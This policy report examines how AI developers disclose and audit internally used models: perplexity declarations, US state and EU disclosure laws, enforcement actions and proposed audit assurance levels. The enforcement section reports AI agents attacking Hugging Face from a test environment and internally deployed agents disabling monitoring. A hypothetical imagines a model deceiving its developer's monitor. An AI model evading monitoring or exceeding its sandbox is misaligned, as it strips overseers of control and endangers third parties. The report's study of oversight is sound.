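OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had held out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives several of the values, from which the last two columns follow:

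| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce important mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13-model series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The chart also includes an internal model,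 which shows that OpenAI had an unreleased base model that predicted this code better than GPT-6.2 Astra's base model did.

The shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series does not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He says Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against computing power. He also mentions the amount of code in the training data as one source of gains, and a model trained on more code could improve more on this test than elsewhere.

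Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself gives. Developers use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any useful task, reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. The third is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a system can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was a much stronger product. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

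*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower score does not always mean more correct predictions. Suppose model A ranks the right token first in nine places out of ten, giving it a probability of 0.6 each time, and gives it 0.3 in the tenth. Model B ranks the right token first in only eight places, but gives it 0.9 there and 0.2 in the other two. B scores 0.41 and A scores 0.58, so B appears better because it is more confident when it is right.

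Differences between tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 80 nats on the same 400-byte passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62. Dividing by the length in bytes instead gives both models 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons.

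Microsoft has already run the test on its own model, MAI-2 Base, using the same data and tokenizer with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that another company can run the test, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores, since Microsoft was measuring its own model. An auditor could confirm them by identifying each checkpoint by its hash and rerunning the calculation. The result would hardly depend on elicitation or a harness, which caused much of the disagreement over Sol and Astra. The auditor would still need to search the training data for copies of the test code, because a model that has seen the code will predict it too well.

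### Reasons to overstate or understate

Each declaration has several audiences, and what impresses an investor may alarm a regulator.

| Declaration | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Automation index | It suggests that Claude speeds up valuable work, and supports Anthropic's call to slow the frontier | A high figure could help show that Anthropic has crossed its own safety threshold for AI research |
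| Research intern | It shows progress towards the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 | It brings OpenAI closer to its threshold for self-improvement |
| Critical cyber level | It advertises the model's strength to security agencies | It leads to restrictions and can delay sales |
| Mathematical results | They bring prestige, especially if people gave little help | Rivals learn how strong the unreleased model is |
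| Perplexity | A low score impresses investors and recruits | A low score could breach a future limit |

OpenAI's Critical designation is more believable than most declarations of progress because the company restricted functions that it could otherwise have sold. Claims that bring no new duties deserve less trust.

Limits on perplexity could give developers a reason to report higher scores instead of lower ones. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. Microsoft has committed to sharing its progress, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another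 developer agreeing to the limits. To stay above a perplexity limit, a company could test on harder code, report an older checkpoint or put more effort into later training, which the score doesn't reflect. Developers should therefore agree on the test data and the rules for choosing checkpoints before they agree on a limit.

### What a declaration adds without an audit

A public declaration creates a dated record of a claim. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, so readers will be able to compare next year's index with the August 2026 figure of 26% and ask about any change of method.

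A public statement can also create legal exposure, which makes it more credible but can discourage a company from making it. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores, but explained that it might have to wait because it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue over false or misleading statements, including important omissions, in the document a company files for such a sale. If Anthropic now published a significant figure that it already had at the time, investors might ask why it had left the figure out. OpenAI did not face this problem, so Anthropic's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide.

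A specific claim gives auditors something to check and staff something to hold the company to. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, who had left OpenAI's safety staff, on later negotiations over what assessors could see. Balesni had asked colleagues why there were any negotiations, given Altman's public commitment. Without that commitment, he could have objected that the access was inadequate, but not that OpenAI had broken a promise.

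Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that could later embarrass them. This is too optimistic for internal models, because a record deters false statements only if somebody may eventually discover the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks when no outsider can check.

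### What to disclose, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose what to declare. Charnock and colleagues instead offer a common list of 15 questions under four headings, summarised here with the details they suggest a developer could keep from the public.

| Heading | What the developer would report | What could go only to regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research; internal models' share of internal inference; broad differences in ability | Exact use of computing power; relations between models, until a short delay has passed |
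| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to training pipelines that a human expert reviews, and how | The specific pipelines; details of the models' autonomy; possibly the review figures |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; how the developer stress-tested them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Designs of monitors and classifiers; sensitive test results |
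| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; worrying behaviours and planned responses; how the company reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Which employees have access; details of audits |

They would start with four items: the behaviours a developer monitors and its planned responses, the broad differences in ability, the safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted. These questions should rank higher in a transparency audit, because an auditor can compare a stated number of deployments with the company's logs.

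Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, which can miss internal work unrelated to the release.

The strongest reason for confidentiality is to protect safeguards, since a detailed account of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Avoiding embarrassment is a weaker reason, but a company that must publish every bad result may avoid looking closely for problems. Reporting such findings only to regulators avoids this, although the public then has to trust the regulators to act. Publicity could also let a company use rivals' weaker governance as a reason not to improve its own.

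### The case for much wider openness

Any fixed list depends on somebody knowing in advance what to ask. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in an assessment of AI companies, METR had to tie each question to a specific risk, so it could not make open requests such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. The researcher favours "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers see and could run the same experiments, while model weights and customer data would stay protected. Scientists could then notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

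The same post acknowledges that this would practically wipe out very valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. It predicts a more limited system based on outside auditing. Wider publication could also make rivals race harder, especially if it showed that they were close.

Companies may still exaggerate how much secrecy they need. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes figures such as OpenAI's perplexity scores as closely guarded trade secrets, yet OpenAI published them. Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that the numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. That goes too far, because publishing results does less harm to a company that is pleased with them than to one that has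 fallen behind. Still, a single score per model doesn't show competitors how to improve their own models.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that companies publish more about the science of AI progress, AI's ability to automate research, their own use of AI for this, how they handle the risks, and the values they train models to follow. Fist and colleagues argue that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends; OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020. They would leave out some recent breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. They also oppose a legal duty to publish the science, and would make public disclosure compulsory only for how companies manage risk. Without a duty to publish the science, OpenAI could stop publishing its perplexity scores whenever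 they became inconvenient.

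## Disclosure and audit laws in the United States and the European Union

California and the European Union already require developers of the largest models to publish or report certain facts about them, and New York and Illinois will follow. Most of these duties begin when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so the public learns little about models that only staff use. The state laws partly fill this gap by requiring confidential reports on internal use, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an annual audit.

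### Reporting under the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, based its reporting requirement on a model's training rather than its release. It directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the finished model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous.

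The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to declare each cluster's location and computing power. The requirement applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report quarterly, including on training planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. None of the three state laws that followed requires a developer to tell the government about a training run before it starts.

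### Who the current laws cover

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a major amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

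The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with that chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Company registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
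| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same computing threshold; heavier duties from $500 million | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties where training used more than 10^25 operations |
| What counts as release | Making a model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Much the same | Much the same, with a further exception for research | First supplying a model on the EU market in the course of business |
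| Due by release | Public transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Notice to the Commission, technical documentation and a public summary of training content; a safety report to the EU's AI Office under the Code |
| Internal use | Large developers' public safety frameworks must cover it; confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Much the same | Much the same | Under the Code, the safety report describes how the developer has used the model |
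| Who checks | State officials; no required audit | State officials; no required audit | An independent auditor every year, and state officials | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

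Summaries of New York's penalties differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, while Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law in December 2025 gave $3 million for repeat violations. Either amount is small for a leading developer. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

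SB 53 and the Illinois law count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward their computing thresholds. If Northfield, the invented developer, used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 3 × 10^25 for later stages, its model would cross the state threshold partway through the later stages. It would have passed the EU's lower threshold much earlier. New York's original bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but lawmakers replaced that definition with California's.

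California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

The revenue test creates a larger gap. A well-funded company that trained a very powerful model and sold nothing might have revenue below $500 million. It would then not have to report on internal use to California or undergo an audit in Illinois, even though all its use of the model was internal. The test counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large parent company could not avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

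### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Use by the developer's own staff is therefore not deployment, however extensive. Access mainly for evaluation doesn't count either, so a developer can bring in auditors without triggering the duties that apply to deployment.

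This definition helps determine whether Claude Mythos Preview was deployed, since Anthropic described it both as released to a few partners and as not released. Giving it to outside testers before 7 April 2026 probably did not count as deployment. It probably was deployed when companies received it to find weaknesses in their own software, because they were using it for their own work. A limited preview can therefore require a transparency report even if the general public never gets access. The report can be part of a system card, such as the one Anthropic published on 7 April.

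The same definition could miss a developer's best model if the developer sells only a distilled version. Suppose Northfield trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for use only by its staff, then sells a smaller model distilled from it with 2 × 10^25. The larger model needs no transparency report because no third party can use it, and the smaller one may need none because it is below SB 53's threshold. A regulator could argue that the smaller model is a modification of the larger one, so the original training counts toward the threshold. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed. The smaller model would exceed the EU's threshold either way.

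Under the EU Act, "placing on the market" means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" can include a company's own use, but it applies to AI systems and not to models by themselves. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarised Northfield's meetings would probably qualify for this exception. A model that wrote most of the code for Northfield's products might not, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about one that generated training data for a later product.

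### The Illinois audit

SB 315 adds a provision that the California and New York laws lack, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves, towards independent verification. The enacted text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk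 that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

The framework matters most for internal use. It must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use evades the company's oversight. To check whether Northfield had followed such a framework, an auditor would almost certainly need to find out which models its staff were using. However, the Act doesn't require an inventory of models or a search for undeclared ones. Northfield also writes the framework, so it could define "extensively" to exclude a model used by 50 engineers, and the auditor would still find that it had complied.

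The required audit does not cover Section 15 of the Act, on reporting serious incidents to the state. An auditor would examine how Northfield's framework deals with incidents, but would not have to check that Northfield had reported each incident on time.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience in employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the company still chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. Section 10 does not require the company to rotate auditors or an auditor to wait before taking a job at the company. It also leaves open whether a valuable consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

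The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect secrets, the company can make the auditor read material on its premises and can forbid copying or even note-taking. A ban on notes would make it hard to compare access logs with computing records, which can run to millions of lines. The auditor would have to argue that the ban denied reasonably necessary access.

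The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who carried out the audit, explain how the auditor handled conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report as an attestation, and the Act does not require a matching one from a company officer.

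Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the company may still apply the permitted redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the full evidence. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published results could come well after January 2028.

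Illinois may let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule requires substantially equivalent independent audits. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not legally require such audits.

Two California bills took other approaches to auditing, but neither had become law by the end of 2025. As it stood that year, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection could attract developers who would resist a mandate, but it could also encourage them to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would complement Illinois's law, which requires competent auditors but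 does not list any. It would do little by itself in California, where SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

### Six months of internal use under each law

Suppose Northfield's staff start using its model N7 for real work on 1 February 2028, and Northfield puts it on sale on 1 August. N7 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Northfield has revenue of $2 billion a year, has signed the EU's Code, and sells its products in Europe.

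| Rules | From February to July | When N7 goes on sale | If N7 never goes on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, had it survived | The Commerce Department already knows about the training and the test results | No separate public report | The Commerce Department has the same information |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public gets a transparency report with N7's release date, uses and risk summaries | Only the confidential summaries |
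| New York | State officials receive similar summaries, if the law covers N7 | The public gets a similar report | Only the confidential summaries |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency receives similar summaries; an auditor may see the records behind them | The public gets a similar report | The confidential summaries, and anything about N7 left in the redacted audit report |
| European Union | The Commission has probably received notice that N7 exceeds the computing threshold | The AI Office receives a report that covers N7's earlier use; the public gets a summary of its training content | Possibly nothing, if internal use falls outside the Act |

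Even after the sale, the state laws would not require Northfield to tell the public that staff had used N7 since February, because the transparency report must give the release date but not the date of first internal use. The EU's Code comes closer to requiring this. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that the developer describe how it has used the model, including in developing and evaluating other models, but the description goes to the AI Office, not the public.

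SB 53 requires developers to submit a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It doesn't state how soon Northfield must assess a new model, so if Northfield's last assessment concerned an older model, its summary in April might not mention N7. The law also doesn't require the summary to name each model or give its number of users. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

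New York's claim to a report depends on where N7 is. Wiley quotes the Act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) instead describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available there. If Northfield trained N7 in Texas and only its Californian staff used it, New York might have no claim to a report before 1 August. Under the wording Wiley quotes, the state's claim would be stronger if employees worked with N7 in a New York office.

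In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice could arrive months before anyone uses the model. But the AI Act defines a provider partly by what it places on the market, so Northfield would have a much stronger argument for not notifying the Commission if it never intended to sell N7.

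An incident could bring N7 to the authorities' attention sooner. If N7 deceived Northfield's monitoring system in April, outside any test designed to elicit deception and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, Northfield would have to report it. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery, and Illinois requires it within 72 hours of the company having enough facts to reasonably believe the incident happened. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

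Information could also come from staff. SB 53 and the Illinois law protect employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if their work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who simply used N7 every day would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

### The case against release as the trigger

Release is a convenient time to legally require disclosure, because outsiders can usually see it happen and companies already write system cards then. The main objection is that much of the danger may come earlier. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and an AI agent can damage a company's network or interfere with its research before any customer has access. A transparency report published in August would come six months too late to help anyone judge N7's internal use in February.

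A second objection is that requiring a report before a release could lower the report's quality. Companies are often in a hurry to launch, so the staff writing it will be under pressure to finish quickly. Some of them may also be needed for the safety work itself.

Disclosure duties that apply only when a model is released could also encourage delay, since a company that keeps its best model internal avoids publishing anything about it. This effect is probably weak under the present state laws, because a transparency report costs little compared with the revenue from a leading model, and a company that is ready to sell is unlikely to wait to avoid writing one. The incentive would be stronger if the report revealed something embarrassing, if the law required an expensive evaluation that could block the sale, or if the company could gain more from using the model in its own research than from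 selling it.

Duties that began on the first day of internal use would address the timing problem but make assessments even more rushed, because staff might have to assess a new checkpoint every few days. Companies would also strongly oppose revealing their unreleased products.

Periodic reports avoid some of these problems. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They observe that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports triggered by changes are more informative but depend on the company noticing and admitting the change. They also discuss a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues to require a new report whenever something undermines the safety case, which is the developer's argument that its use of a model is safe enough. The report would be long if capability had jumped and could be short if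 little had changed. Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent updates could again lead companies to rush.

A narrower rule could require public reports only on models that are much more capable than anything the company sells and that staff have used for more than, say, 60 days. Northfield would have to report N7 to regulators on 1 April. If the law allowed another 90 days before publication, the public would learn about N7 on 30 June, a month before the sale. This would protect most launch plans, but it needs a test for "much more capable", and developers could dispute the result in the same ways as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule based only on the length of internal use would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can establish that from logs, but it would also cover many unimportant models.

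Nobody has measured the drawbacks of periodic reports well. Charnock and colleagues leave staff time and money out of their analysis, though they expect later reports to take fairly little of either because a company can reuse its model cards, evaluation results and the confidential summaries that the states already require. Public versions could also encourage competitors to race. Relying on a schedule creates a safety risk too, because between reports regulators have to judge new models by evidence about older ones. This works only if progress is slow enough and the safeguards have some margin, so faster progress would call for more frequent reports.

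The state laws' confidential summaries are already the beginnings of such a system. The most useful change would be a modest addition to each summary, a list of every model that staff had used for real work in the previous three months, with the date of first use and the approximate number of users. Northfield would need to compile that list anyway to manage its risks, and rivals would not see it. Illinois's auditors could then compare the list with the company's logs.

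### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information the same month. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. A formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a request asks about all of a developer's models, an answer that omits one is incomplete, and the Commission could fine the developer for it.

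The most important US action followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa told OpenAI to preserve all related records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection laws. OpenAI had been testing two models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, and one of them was not available to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July.

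California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He brought the suit under the state's Unfair Competition Law and also claimed public nuisance, according to CBS News. His office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

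Neither CBS News nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a case under the older Unfair Competition Law, which also covers unlawful business practices. But the older law has advantages over SB 53 in this case. SB 53 penalises failures to publish, report or follow a framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not directly forbid careless testing. Its penalty section also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any resulting profits.

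Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with secure testing environments and monitoring systems. His office has counted at least 80 incidents. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could instead count violations another way, such as by misleading statement or by affected user.

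The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer after something has gone wrong. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The article cites CyberScoop's report that the complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and has published its own technical report and an independent one. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records through the court.

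The suit refers to internal deployment as well as testing. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Depending on what the agents did, their behavior might count under SB 53 as deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, which a company must report within 15 days. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot readily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

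## A proposal for four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how far to rely on an audit. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts get secure access to a developer's confidential information. The experts check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge how well its systems and working practices meet the standards that apply to them. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Without the standards, a company could pass by claiming almost nothing, such as that it had thought about safety before a release.

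The proposal came out alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. AVERI develops audit standards and looks for ways to get companies to accept audits. It does not intend to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several people who co-wrote the proposal work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company.

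### Why the audit covers the company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor treats one part as if it stood for the whole. For example, a company might change a model's tools or filters after the test, so the same checkpoint behaves differently. Or it might protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly.

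The abstraction error that matters most for a transparency audit is "portfolio blindness". A developer has many checkpoints, research models and internal tools, and an auditor may examine only the best-known system. Readers could then wrongly apply an accurate finding about that system to everything the company runs.

To avoid such errors, the auditor looks at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. If a company cannot account for its own computing power, it may have lost track of its activities or be misleading the auditor.

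### Access, duration and trust at each level

Each level includes all the access the auditor gets at the levels below it. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor may conclude | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several checkpoints through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Standard tests did or did not reveal dangerous capabilities in one system | Most of what the company says, including which systems exist |
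| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; records of how the company divides its computing power; interviews across departments | The company did or did not follow its policies in the areas examined | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; detailed computing records; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | There were or were not undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
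| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company did or did not comply, even if it tried to cheat | Nobody used a method of evasion that was completely new to the experts |

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one the company has deployed. At AAL-3, everything the company does is open to examination by default, which is not usually the case. A very skeptical party still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, so an agreement between rival governments might need AAL-4.

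Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best.

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with significant investment. The last two dates look optimistic, because one technique they cite, which lets an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets, had worked only on small models that were not in production.

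### What an auditor could sign about Northfield

Brundage and colleagues do not apply their levels to the claims "this is our most capable model" and "it is not in use". The statements below, whose wording and figures are invented, illustrate how the levels could apply to Northfield and its model N7.

| Level | "N7 is our most capable model" | "N7 is not in use" |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "N7 scored highest of the three models Northfield gave us. Northfield states that it has no stronger model." | "Northfield states that its staff use N7 only for testing. The documents it gave us are consistent with this." |
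| AAL-2 | "N7 scored highest of the models we found in Northfield's records and interviews. We did not search for hidden models." | "We examined a sample of N7's logs from July to September and found only tests." |
| AAL-3 | "N7 scored highest of all the models we found. Computing records show no undisclosed training run above 10^24 operations." | "We monitored Northfield's systems from July to September and found no use of N7 except testing." |
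| AAL-4 | "We would expect to have found a stronger model even if Northfield had tried to hide it." | "We would expect to have found any significant use of N7 even if Northfield had tried to hide it." |

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the two levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the near term, cannot reliably detect undisclosed training runs or hidden systems. Audits at these levels therefore cannot confirm either claim, though they may refute one.

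The capability claim remains hard to verify even at AAL-3. A small amount of extra training, below the agreed threshold, could produce a model that beats N7, and the ranking also depends on which tests are used. The auditor should name both the threshold and the tests in the signed statement.

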